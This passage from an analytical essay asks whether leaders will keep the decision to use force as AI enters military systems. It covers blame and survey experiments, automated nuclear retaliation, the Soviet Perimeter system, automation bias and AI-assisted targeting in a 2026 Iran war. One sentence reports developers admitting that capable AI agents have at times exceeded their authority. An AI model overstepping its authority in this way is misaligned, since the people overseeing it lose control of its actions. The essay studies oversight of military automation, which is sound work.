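A government might also value confusion about whether it intended an attack. If its drone sinks a patrol boat, it can blame the software, which gives both sides a way to back down, much as President Trump's suggestion that a general had made a mistake may have done in 2019. For a leader who wants deniable violence, this could outweigh the loss of clarity. But the excuse does not help a leader who wants the opponent to understand the attack as a warning, and it becomes less believable with repetition. A victim may also reject it from the start, reasoning that whoever released the system accepted the risk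 of what it did.

### Answering for the result

A leader who expects to answer for a war has a reason to control how it starts. The same expectation might also lead him to hand the decision to a machine, so that it would share the blame. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested whether an algorithm reduces blame in this way, using a judge instead of a president. Respondents read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then caused an accident that killed a pedestrian. In one version the judge decided alone. In the others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation or prison. The first study combined two American samples, one of 923 people who had passed attention checks and one of 1,842.

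When the judge followed an algorithm's advice to grant probation, respondents blamed the judge about 9 percent more than when the judge decided alone. When the judge overruled its advice to imprison the driver, the increase was about 6 percent. Respondents also blamed the algorithm. The effects were small, between 0.16 and 0.28 standard deviations, and had no detectable influence on whether people would vote for the judge. Advice from a human expert had much the same effect, and a second study on a new sample found no significant difference in blame. Using an algorithm apparently does a decision-maker little harm with the public, but it doesn't protect them from blame either. The second study also found some evidence that people blamed the judge more if they thought the judge had let the algorithm take over the job. This is the closest either study comes to measuring the effect of delegation,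 although the judge still made the decision in every version of the story.

However, leaders act on the blame they expect, and they may expect an algorithm to reduce it even if it would not. Ozer and colleagues cite research by Albright on bail hearings in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50 percent more likely in marginal cases. Albright suggests that judges expected less blame for a mistake if the algorithm had recommended the decision. A defence minister might expect the same when following an algorithm's recommendation on the use of force.

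Public opinion gives leaders only a weak reason to be cautious about military AI. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a scale from 1 to 7. In every country, they gave the lowest average rating to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention. But that rating fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89.

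People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less willing to accept that system, but belief in the general benefits of AI was about four times as strong a predictor. Across all six uses combined, each additional point of belief in AI's benefits was associated with 0.45 points more support, and each additional point of hawkishness with 0.17 points more, while principled objection made almost no difference. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in support, so a leader in any of the nine countries would find people on both sides.

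The survey described only a defensive system in a battle already under way. Respondents might have been less tolerant of software that started the war. AI Frontiers predicts a public outcry if a leader proposed putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons, and cites a finding that only 3 percent of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". That prediction seems sound for nuclear weapons, but the survey gives little reason to expect an outcry over an armed patrol drone before it kills the wrong people.

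### Keeping control of subordinates

Authoritarian leaders have good reason to fear their generals, and AI Frontiers argues that they are even less inclined than elected leaders to give up important decisions. Its example is China's Chairman Responsibility System, under which only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the general secretary of the Communist Party, has the authority to launch nuclear weapons. It also cites a study of over 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This evidence is thin, because a secret programme would be unlikely to appear in published requests, and we cannot tell from a formal rule about who may launch what the chairman might authorise in advance. But AI Frontiers also describes a Chinese effort to use AI to direct military operations more closely from Beijing, as one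 would expect from leaders who wanted obedience.

Democratic leaders also guard their authority. Kennedy let McNamara, his own appointee, act for him only under two conditions. An aide to Khrushchev recalled that he was seriously alarmed that a middle-rank commander had ordered the missile fired. Ivanov and Malinovsky (1962) told Khrushchev in *Memorandum from S. P. Ivanov and R. Malinovsky to N. S. Khrushchev* that the aim had been to keep the photographs out of American hands, but did not mention that the shot had broken an order. The crisis seems to have influenced how Soviet leaders later controlled their nuclear weapons in Eastern Europe.

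But leaders who want control could just as easily prefer machines. A program does not plot against the government, so a dictator who fears a coup might well choose software over an officer corps. A program also doesn't lose patience when regimental commanders keep calling. A computer following Pliev's order to fire only when attacked would not have shot Anderson down.

A leader who let an AI system decide when to attack would still depend on the people who wrote it, maintained it and supplied its data. Those people would gain some of a general's power while attracting less attention. Developers of the most capable AI agents have also admitted that these agents have at times exceeded their authority. Even if engineers solved that problem, a leader anxious about control would mainly want a machine that carried out his orders exactly, and would have little reason to want one that chose when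 to attack. The exception is a leader who fears that an enemy will kill him or cut him off before he can give an order. That danger is one of the main arguments for automatic retaliation.

### Leaders who do not hold back

Kennedy in 1962 and Trump in 2019 both held back, but any collection of famous near misses will include leaders who did. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, make the broader claim that leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, and give this as one reason why AI is unlikely to cause a major war. That tendency has serious exceptions.

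On 4 August 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported that North Vietnamese boats were attacking them, two days after a real attack in the same waters. The commander on the scene soon warned that freak weather and an overeager sonar operator might explain many of the reports, and recommended a complete evaluation before any further action. President Johnson ordered air strikes that day. Historians generally agree that the second attack never happened. A rule requiring physical evidence or even a day's delay would have held him back.

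Pride and anger can be as dangerous as bad information. When Egypt's President Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal in July 1956, the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, took it as a personal challenge and compared Nasser with the dictators of the 1930s. Egypt promised to compensate the shareholders and kept most shipping moving, but Britain and France attacked that autumn anyway, on a pretext they had secretly arranged with Israel. A rule that permitted force only if Egypt closed the canal would have prevented the attack, since Egypt blocked the canal only after the bombing began.

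Leaders also judge worse when they are rushed, so the power to hold back is less useful to a leader who has only ten minutes to decide. AI Frontiers notes that people tend to fix on the first ideas raised, and that many of the most dangerous American options in the Cuban missile crisis came from its early days and were dropped after further discussion.

Grechko belongs on this list too. Pliev's order, if applied automatically, would have saved Anderson's life on 27 October 1962, because it forbade force unless the Americans attacked. The American plan, if automated, would have required a strike on Soviet troops that day, because it called for force once a condition occurred. A government can bind itself with prohibitions, such as a mandatory delay, a second signature or a lock on the weapon, without automating the decision to attack. Tonkin and Suez are therefore good arguments for restraining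 leaders, but poor ones for automating retaliation. They also do little to weaken the forecast that leaders will keep the decision for themselves, because a proud or angry leader is unlikely to see his own temper as a reason to give it up.

### Below the nuclear threshold

All four reasons look stronger when nuclear weapons are involved than they are in other crises. The need to be able to stop remains the strongest without them, because it applies to any campaign meant to compel, including a blockade, a series of air raids or repeated cyberattacks. But it only supports keeping the power to halt force, which leaders could do even if a machine fired the first shot.

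Leaders want to keep the power to hold back partly because they need to send a message the opponent can understand. This need applies to conventional force as much as to nuclear force, and it is strongest for the first shot of a crisis, when the opponent has the least information. It largely disappears when a government wants to do damage without acknowledging it, as in covert sabotage.

Blame is a weaker reason for keeping control when the stakes are small. A prime minister will have to answer for a bombed city but may never hear about a damaged drone. The wish to control subordinates also has limits, because no leader can make every decision. Kennedy kept the decision to bomb the missile site but delegated the decision to fire on attacking MiGs, although either could have killed Soviet personnel. He could wait a day to retaliate against the site, but a pilot under attack would have to fire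 back immediately. Leaders who hand decisions to machines will probably start with this kind of immediate defence. Even that would be risky, because a dogfight over Cuba on 28 October could have set off the same exchange that Kennedy had avoided the night before.

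## The case for making retaliation automatic

A leader's power to hold back can weaken his threats, because an opponent who knows he can still back down may expect him to, especially if carrying out the threat would hurt the leader more than giving way. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government would be 20 worse off if it lost a disputed island and 100 worse off if it fought a war over it. Once the opponent has taken the island, the government does better to accept the loss. The opponent can foresee this, so it takes the island. If the government had been unable to accept the loss, and the opponent had known this, the opponent would have stayed away and the government would have lost nothing. A leader who thinks ahead therefore has a reason to give the decision away, which is what the claim says leaders are unlikely to do.

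### Commitment, chance and automatic response

Schelling used the term "commitment" for giving up one's own options to influence an opponent. The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver tears out his steering wheel and throws it from the window where the other can see it, only the other driver can prevent the crash.

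Most commitments are less drastic and leave a leader able to back down, but with more to lose by doing so. Suppose a president promises on television to defend the island, and would lose another 90 in reputation by breaking the promise. He would now lose 110 by giving way and 100 by going to war. He should fight, but he would still have to give the order, and the opponent may doubt that he would.

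With Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, war can start without anyone deciding to start it. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two climbers roped together. One climber cannot credibly threaten to jump, since he would die too, but he can move closer to the edge, where he might slip. Similarly, a government that would lose 100 in a war would never choose one to save an island worth 20, but it could accept a 10 percent risk of that war, because the expected loss is only 10. An opponent that would lose as much in the war but values the island at only 5 should give way before running the same risk.

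An automatic response is a commitment that removes the last human decision. A machine retaliates if a set condition occurs, and nothing about this is random as long as the machine works. Strategists sometimes confuse this with the threat left to chance. *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) treats a device that Schelling imagined, a "little black box", as an autonomous launch system. It quotes Schelling's view that the more automatic the response, the less reason an enemy has to test the owner's intentions. But in another passage it quotes, the box is a lottery, which starts a war "if the right (or wrong) combination comes up on any given day". A lottery suits compellence, because it puts an opponent in danger every day until the opponent gives way. An automatic response is better suited to deterrence, since an opponent that stays behind the line is safe. In practice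 sensors make mistakes, so any automatic response also carries a small, unwanted risk of retaliating when the condition has not occurred.

Johnson adds that danger neither side controls has a possible advantage, since leaders may find it less humiliating to back down from such a danger than from a rival's show of will. He also cites research suggesting that the desire for revenge makes leaders readily commit to retaliation they would reject if they weighed the consequences. If opponents expect vengeance, they already believe many threats that seem irrational, and a machine would add less to the credibility of those threats.

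### Automated threats put to voters and MPs

No state is known to have used an automated launch system to extract a concession, so the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz ran survey experiments in Britain. They published the study as *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) and described it for a wider audience in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026).

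In their scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia in 2030 and President Putin has warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. Respondents answered questions about this vague warning, then read that Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO ignored the warning. Some were told that the decision to launch stayed with Putin, and others that Russian AI systems would launch automatically once early-warning sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order.

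People in the first sample read that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence for the other two samples because a real system might well include an override. Each member of the public saw one version of the nuclear threat, while the MPs saw both in random order. The table shows the effect of automating the threat, compared with the same threat under Putin's control.

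| Sample | Date | Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | Support for crossing it | Belief that Russia would launch by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | September 2023 | About 12 points higher | Lower | About 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public | February 2024 | Higher | No significant change | Higher |
| 117 MPs | October 2024 | No significant change | About 9 points lower | No significant change |

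The MPs' answers matter most because MPs are closest to the people who would decide. On average, they put the chance of nuclear use at 34 percent after the vague warning, 38.5 percent after the threat under Putin's control and 39 percent after the automated one. Automation barely changed their estimate, yet about ten fewer of the 117 MPs were willing to cross the line. Making the threat explicit had a larger effect than automating it, raising reluctance to cross the line by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, while automation added a further 0.18.

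The public's answers point to the assurance dilemma that Pauly describes. In the first sample, automation raised the perceived chance of a nuclear attack by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line, and by about 13 points if it did not. Taken at face value, those answers mean that respondents thought complying would reduce the risk no more under an automated threat than when Putin kept the decision. Even so, 20 percent strongly opposed crossing the line under the automated threat, compared with 10.9 percent under the threat Putin controlled.

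A comparison of risks cannot fully explain the MPs' answers, and Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two other influences. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine that nobody could reason with, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. They may also have thought voters would forgive them more readily for backing down from a computer.

The experiments therefore give some support to the idea that automation makes threats work better, though the effect is modest and the explanation for it differs across the three samples. They tested how targets react, but did not directly test whether a leader would build a system that retaliates automatically. Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders are unlikely to take such an extreme step, at least with nuclear weapons.

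### The Soviet Perimeter system

The closest real example of automatic retaliation is Perimeter, a Soviet Cold War system also known as the Dead Hand. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, base their description largely on interviews that former Soviet officers and officials gave in the 1990s. Leaders would switch the system on in a crisis. Sensors for light, radiation, ground tremors and air pressure would then monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If they detected one, the system would check its communications with the General Staff. If no order to halt came within a set period, between about fifteen minutes and an hour, launch authority would pass to duty officers in an underground bunker. They would fire rockets that flew over the country and transmitted launch codes to the missiles in their silos.

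The witnesses disagree about how much of this existed. Some say the Soviet Union studied such a system, and perhaps developed it, but never put it into service. Others say it was active but are vague about how automatic it was. Both groups could be right if the first group meant a version with no people in it. Schwartz and Horowitz write that Perimeter may still be active in some form, and Johnson mentions but does not endorse media claims that it now uses AI.

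According to former officers, the purpose of Perimeter was to calm Soviet leaders. A leader who sees an ambiguous warning of attack may think that he has to launch at once or lose his weapons. With Perimeter switched on, he could hold back for as long as he was alive, because retaliation would follow even if the warning was true and he was killed. The Soviet government did not tell the Americans about the system, as it would have needed to do if the purpose had been to frighten them.

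On most accounts, Perimeter left the launch to people and would have acted only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil, long after the crisis had become a war. It therefore does not refute the claim. But in building it, the Soviet government did set in advance the conditions under which its own leaders would lose control of the decision.

### What false alarms cost

An automatic response has to deter enough challenges to make up for the times it fires by mistake. In an invented example, a war does 100 units of harm. Each crisis carries a 10 percent chance that the opponent will deliberately cross the red line and a separate 4 percent chance of a false alarm.

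An automatic response halves the chance of a challenge to 5 percent, but every challenge and every false alarm triggers it. Its expected loss is 5 percent of 100 from challenges plus 4 percent of 100 from false alarms, or 9.

Leaders who decide case by case face a challenge the full 10 percent of the time. They retaliate against half of the challenges, for an expected loss of 5. They let the other half pass, losing 20 each time, which adds 1. They also mistake one false alarm in ten for a real challenge, which adds 0.4. Their total expected loss is 6.4, which is lower than the machine's even though they face twice as many challenges.

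Automation has the better total only if false alarms occur in fewer than about 1.1 percent of crises. The table shows how both totals change when one assumption changes and the rest stay the same.

| Change | Automatic response | Leaders decide |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 6.4 |
| False alarms occur in 1 percent of crises | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| The machine cuts challenges to 2 percent | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Letting a challenge pass costs 100 | 9.0 | 10.4 |

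Leaders do not have to be especially wise to keep their advantage over the machine. With the original figures, they could misread three out of four false alarms and still do no worse.

A designer could cut false alarms by requiring two signs of attack, as Perimeter reportedly did with an explosion and a dead telephone line. If each sign appeared falsely in 4 percent of crises, independently of the other, both would appear falsely together in only 0.16 percent. The automatic response would then lose about 5.2, clearly less than the leaders would. But an accident at a military headquarters could shake the sensors and cut the line at once, so the true figure for false alarms would be higher. Requiring two signs also means the system fails to deter any attack that produces only one.

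### Fear of the first blow

This comparison assumes that the leaders survive the challenge and still have forces to use. If the first blow could kill them or destroy their missiles, letting it pass might be as bad as war, as in the last row of the table, and automation would have the lower expected loss. An opponent who saw that chance might also be more tempted to strike. If that raised the probability of a challenge to 20 percent under human control but left it at 5 percent under automation, the expected loss would be 20.4 under human control and still 9 under automation.

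This is why second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, matters so much to the argument. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that the more confident a state is in that capability, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. A state whose submarines will survive an attack can treat a warning as possibly false, because it can still retaliate later if the warning proves true, but a state that could lose its ability to retaliate within half an hour has more to fear from missing an attack. In 2019 Horowitz and his colleagues reported that Chinese officials worried most about failing to detect a real attack, whereas their American counterparts worried most about false alarms.

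Horowitz says North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might find automation tempting. He thinks Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers could stem from its weakness in conventional forces, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. The United States chose not to pursue an uncrewed nuclear bomber. While it was developing the B-21, the general in charge of its bombers said he liked having a man in the loop.

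These examples fit the argument, but Horowitz concedes that there is only early evidence of how armed forces will bring AI into their nuclear systems. Weakness can also be a reason to avoid automation. A mistaken North Korean launch against the United States would probably end the North Korean government, so the state with the most to fear from missing an attack may also have the most to fear from a false alarm. A government that expects to lose its leaders can instead delegate launch authority to people, as Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did in various circumstances. Such officers can act after the capital is destroyed, and they can also judge that a warning is false.

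AI could make more governments feel exposed by helping their rivals find mobile missile launchers and submarines. Horowitz doubts that AI will soon do this well enough for a disarming strike. A launcher may have moved by the time a missile arrives, and tracking submarines across an ocean would take a huge number of sensors. But a government that believed its rivals could track its submarines would feel the same pressure to automate retaliation even if it was wrong.

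### Conventional crises

Schwartz and Horowitz leave conventional threats to future research. Much of the argument about first strikes does not apply to them, because most conventional attacks leave the government in place and able to decide how to respond. After the Cheonan sank, South Korea had weeks to choose a response and had lost no options except, arguably, a legal one.

The main exception is a fait accompli, such as the seizure of an island or a border town before ministers can meet. An automatic response would remove the attacker's hope that the victim will accept the loss. An order allowing the local commander to open fire would do the same, and the commander could also tell an invasion from a lost patrol.

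Conventional force is also easier to threaten credibly. If a government would lose 15 from a limited strike and its consequences, and 20 from giving way, it prefers to strike. The opponent knows this, so automating the strike would not make the threat more credible. The case for automation is stronger when fighting is somewhat worse than giving way. If the loss from war is 30 in the earlier comparison, and nothing else changes, the results are nearly equal, with a loss of 2.7 under automation and 2.62 when leaders decide. Automation would do better if the false alarm rate fell below 3.7 percent. But false alarms are probably more common in conventional crises, because fishing boats, stray drones and birds around a disputed island can be mistaken for an attack, while a nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else.

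The opponent also has to believe that the response is automatic. In the experiments, respondents read one sentence saying that intelligence agencies had confirmed this. A real rival would see missiles and radars that look the same whether a computer or a person controls them. Horowitz and colleagues compare a state that automates but cannot prove it to a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but cannot get it out of the window, so the other driver doesn't know that he can no longer swerve.

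A government in this position would do better to lie about having built the machine. Suppose, in the original comparison, that the opponent half believes the machine exists, so the chance of a challenge falls only to 7.5 percent. A government that built the machine loses 11.5, because the machine still fires on every false alarm, while one that only claims to have built it and keeps deciding case by case loses 4.9. With these figures, the government loses less by lying than by building the machine, however much the opponent believes the claim. The opponent can do the same calculation, so it has good reason to treat any such announcement as a bluff.

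Schwartz and Horowitz accept that the temptation to bluff is a serious obstacle and that states are unlikely to share the source code for fear of revealing a weakness. But they list reasons why a rival might still believe a state's claim to have automated retaliation. A leader who publicly announces the system stakes his reputation on it, a government that is losing a war may look desperate enough to have built one, and spies may confirm the claim. They argue that a reasonable chance that the system exists may be enough to make the rival hesitate. That is plausible when the punishment is a nuclear attack, but a one-in-five chance that a machine will sink a patrol boat is much less frightening, and a determined opponent may accept it.

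A government can show that a conventional system works by firing it at an opponent, which it can't do with a nuclear system. An opponent that loses a cheap drone within seconds every time it sends one over the line will soon expect to lose the next one. But an alert crew with permission to shoot would have much the same effect, and a government that let a machine shoot down drones might still make its own decision about how to respond to a destroyer.

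Minefields come closer to throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken. Their owner can put up signs so that everyone knows they are there, and can't remove the mines quickly if it loses its nerve. But a minefield only hurts whoever enters it. A battery programmed to strike targets across the border would be a far more serious threat, though its owner could quickly switch it off without the opponent knowing.

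## How the decision can shift to machines while a human still approves it

A government can refuse to build any automatic retaliation system and still let machines determine much of the decision to use force. For example, leaders may approve rules for self-defence that a ship's computer then applies. An officer may have the authority to reject a warning but only a minute to do so. Software may select the facts and options that reach a commander. Two automated forces may react to each other while both governments are still waiting for a first report. A person has approved something in each case, so the forecast that leaders will keep the decision could be formally correct even if they no longer control it in practice.

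### Permission given in advance

Armed forces cannot ask the capital before every shot. American standing rules of engagement let a unit commander respond to a hostile act or to hostile intent, meaning a threat to use force imminently. Weapons-control orders set how sure air-defence crews must be before they fire. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", at anything they have not identified as friendly. A change from tight to free therefore lets crews fire at unidentified aircraft.

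Suppose a government sends a destroyer through disputed waters. Ministers approve the voyage and the rules of engagement. As tension rises, an admiral changes the weapons order from "tight" to "free", and the captain switches the ship's close-in gun to automatic. A contact then meets the computer's criteria for speed and heading, and the gun fires. The ministers, admiral and captain all made their decisions before the contact appeared, and nobody judged the contact itself.

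Leys gives the example of the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that American warships carry as a last defence. Crews can set it to engage incoming missiles automatically, because they could lose the ship while waiting for approval. Shooting down a missile doesn't count against the claim examined here. But the gun reacts to how an object moves, whatever the object is. During an exercise in June 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down the American aircraft that was towing its practice target. An officer had given the order to fire too early, and the gun tracked the aircraft instead of the target. Both airmen ejected safely. The two allies treated the loss as an accident, but rivals in a crisis might not have.

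Withholding permission for a machine to fire on its own can also be dangerous. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf. The ship's Phalanx defensive gun was not in automatic mode, and 37 sailors died. The Navy afterwards stressed to its captains that they did not have to wait to be hit before firing. Just over a year later, the cruiser Vincennes shot down an airliner over the Gulf.

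Software has added a less visible kind of standing permission, the confidence score at which it reports someone or something as a target. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) discusses Lavender, an Israeli system that searches databases of suspected combatants in Gaza. Early reports said that operators had only seconds to approve each strike. The paper argues that those reports were probably wrong, and that Lavender's results reflected the confidence level commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the most important human decision was where to set that level, and changing it could affect more strikes than any officer reviewing them one by one could.

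### Too little time to doubt

A missile skimming the sea at 300 metres a second comes over a warship's radar horizon at roughly 28 kilometres, which leaves about 93 seconds before impact. A missile travelling at 900 metres a second leaves about 31 seconds. The radar needs some of that time to establish a track, and the ship's weapon needs some to reach the missile, so the crew has no time to discuss how to respond to the faster missile. Leys concludes that a human supervisor becomes "at best irrelevant and at worst dangerous" once events move too fast for humans to react.

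A crew can have the right to refuse to fire but no basis for refusing. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The battery's computer had wrongly classified the jet as a missile aimed at the battery's radar. The crew had standing permission to defend themselves and about a minute to decide. Their own communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so most of what they knew about the target came from the computer, and their approval of the launch was hardly an independent check. Leys notes that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software.

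The usual example of a person who refused to accept a machine's warning is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. He was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983 when satellites reported an American missile launch, and then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable, but Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have used hundreds of missiles, that ground radars had not confirmed the launches, and that he did not trust so new a system. He also admitted that he had been far from certain. The false alarm was caused by sunlight on high clouds, which the satellite system had misidentified as missile exhaust. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and officers above him might also have doubted the warning, so nobody can be sure that he alone prevented a war.

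The crew of the Vincennes made the opposite mistake on 3 July 1988. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the captain fired two missiles, and all 290 people aboard died. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The Navy's inquiry supports a narrower claim, that the system recorded correct data and people misidentified the aircraft. The data showed it climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while people in the control room reported that it was descending towards them and associated it with a military code.

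A rule that officers should doubt the machine would have worked in 1983, when a Soviet warning system falsely reported five American missiles, but it would not have saved the 290 people on the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, because the ship's data on the aircraft's altitude were correct. Petrov, the Soviet duty officer, and the crew of the Vincennes both judged the data by what they expected. Petrov expected an American attack to be enormous, so he doubted a report of five missiles. The men on the Vincennes were already in a gunfight and expected an attack from the air, so they took the approaching aircraft for an attacker. They could have checked its altitude on their own displays, but under pressure they did not do so properly. Doubting the warning was also easier for Petrov, because the Soviet Union would launch nothing if he reported a malfunction, whereas a captain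 who believes that an aircraft is attacking him thinks that waiting may kill his crew.

### Who chose the facts and the options

A modern headquarters receives more data than its staff can read. Software discards most of it, labels what remains, ranks the results, and may propose a response and a weapon to use. The commander then chooses from a list. She can reject everything on it, but she can't easily ask about a report the software discarded or an option it never generated.

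Human staffs filter information as well. In 2019 President Trump learned that a strike would kill about 150 Iranians because he asked, and well-designed software might have put that figure at the top of his screen. But one program can serve every headquarters, so one bad assumption can mislead all of them. Its designers also have to decide what is relevant before anyone knows what the crisis will be about. Kahn and colleagues report that some twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System for targeting, performed about as well as a cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the Iraq war. That saves a great deal of labour, but it also removes many people who might have noticed that something looked odd.

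People can rely too much or too little on a machine's advice. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, which includes acting on wrong advice and failing to act because no alert came. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice even when its record justifies trusting it.

To measure both, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, an exercise in May 2025 that members of the public had taken in 2022. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who were no older than 25 and had been to university. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft and decide, from the shape of its wings and tail, whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing, then offered advice, and participants could keep or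 change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

The main results come from the easier rounds, in which the picture alone was enough to find the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials (20 of 516), and members of the public did so in 9 percent (143 of 1,592). These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets had an 8.3 percent chance of following it and members of the public had an 18.2 percent chance.

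The cadets did much better, but the study cannot show why. They scored 77 percent in the practice rounds, while the public scored 52 percent, barely better than a coin toss, and so had more reason to take advice. The gap remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but the cadets were also volunteers, knew more about AI, and took the test three years later. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training helped but say they cannot prove it.

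The study reports far more algorithm aversion, in 44.4 percent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 percent of the public's. These figures are probably much too high. The researchers counted a trial as aversion if the AI was right and the participant did not switch answers, and they seem to have included trials in which the participant was already right and had no reason to switch. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, about 44 percent of them with AI advice. That is roughly 519 rounds, and the researchers' count includes 516. Counting only disagreements would have given about half as many, since the advice was right or wrong at random. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer. The study is therefore only weak evidence about people refusing good advice, though it is good evidence about their following bad advice.

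The study of cadets is only indirect evidence about red lines. Each aircraft was either friendly or hostile, and participants could check the answer against a guide. There is no such guide for judging whether a drone flight was grave enough to justify a strike. The cadets also worked alone for about twelve minutes with nothing at stake, whereas a cabinet argues for hours under great pressure. They always had a recommendation to consider, so the study could not test what happens when a machine leaves something out. That may be the more likely error in a crisis, because a minister will not notice that a reassuring report is missing if she never knew it existed.

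*Algorithms and Influence: Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports survey experiments in which American national security experts were less likely to take military action when an AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. This is evidence against the fear that leaders will strike because a computer recommended it. However, the experts answered before armed forces used such software every day, and familiarity may have made them less wary since. Such caution can also be a mistake if the AI has correctly detected an attack.

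### The war with Iran, 2026

Decision-support software was used in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that President Trump gave the order to attack. Published accounts describe the software's use for targets and weapons, and do not claim that it advised him to go to war.

American commanders have said on the record that AI made them faster. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) reports that, according to a spokesman for US Central Command, which ran the campaign, AI did the initial screening of data so that analysts could concentrate on verification. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by an Air Force officer, reports the command's claim that work that once took hours or days now took seconds. A general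 said AI got intelligence about threats to pilots in two or three seconds instead of twenty or thirty minutes.

Most of the detail about targeting comes from unnamed sources. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that Maven, working with Claude, proposed hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* adds, citing the Guardian, that the platform recommends weapons based on stockpiles and past results, and assesses the legal grounds for a strike. If that is accurate, the software drafts work that planners and lawyers used to do, and their job becomes finding faults in the draft.

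American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or one every 86 seconds. This rate does not show how carefully people reviewed each target, because teams could have worked in parallel and officers had probably reviewed many targets before the war. Fifty teams working around the clock, for example, would each have had 72 minutes per target. Steven Feldstein, a former American official whom O'Connor interviewed, believes that the time for review was extremely short and that mistakes were inevitable.

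A strike on the first day hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab, killing 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to O'Connor. Media reports cite American officials who confirm American involvement, and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November, so outsiders could not tell how much each factor contributed. A person relying on outdated intelligence could have made the same error, and the ignored warnings, if the reports are right, are harder to blame on software.

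Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined the military's early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. Civilian harm rose after Maven was introduced, although this does not prove that Maven caused the rise.

None of this contradicts the claim about coercive crises, because the war had already begun. But choosing a target can settle political questions too. The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, which determined whom the United States could bargain with afterwards. Feldstein argues that leaders mistook the pace and scale of strikes for progress towards victory. O'Connor writes that by July the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that his list of targets was mostly exhausted, and months later Iran was still fighting. A president who receives a thousand ready targets may also find war easier to choose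 than one whose staff would need weeks to prepare them. No public evidence shows that this influenced Trump in February, but it would be the most direct way for targeting software to affect the decision to use force.

Commanders can also lose the ability to work without the software. Hours before the bombing began, Trump barred government agencies from using Anthropic's technology after a dispute about mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but the military kept using the company's model, Claude. A source told the Post that if Anthropic tried to cut off access, the administration could use its legal powers to keep the system until it had a replacement. Officers in that position can't easily stop using the system, even though they can reject individual recommendations.

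### When two automated forces meet

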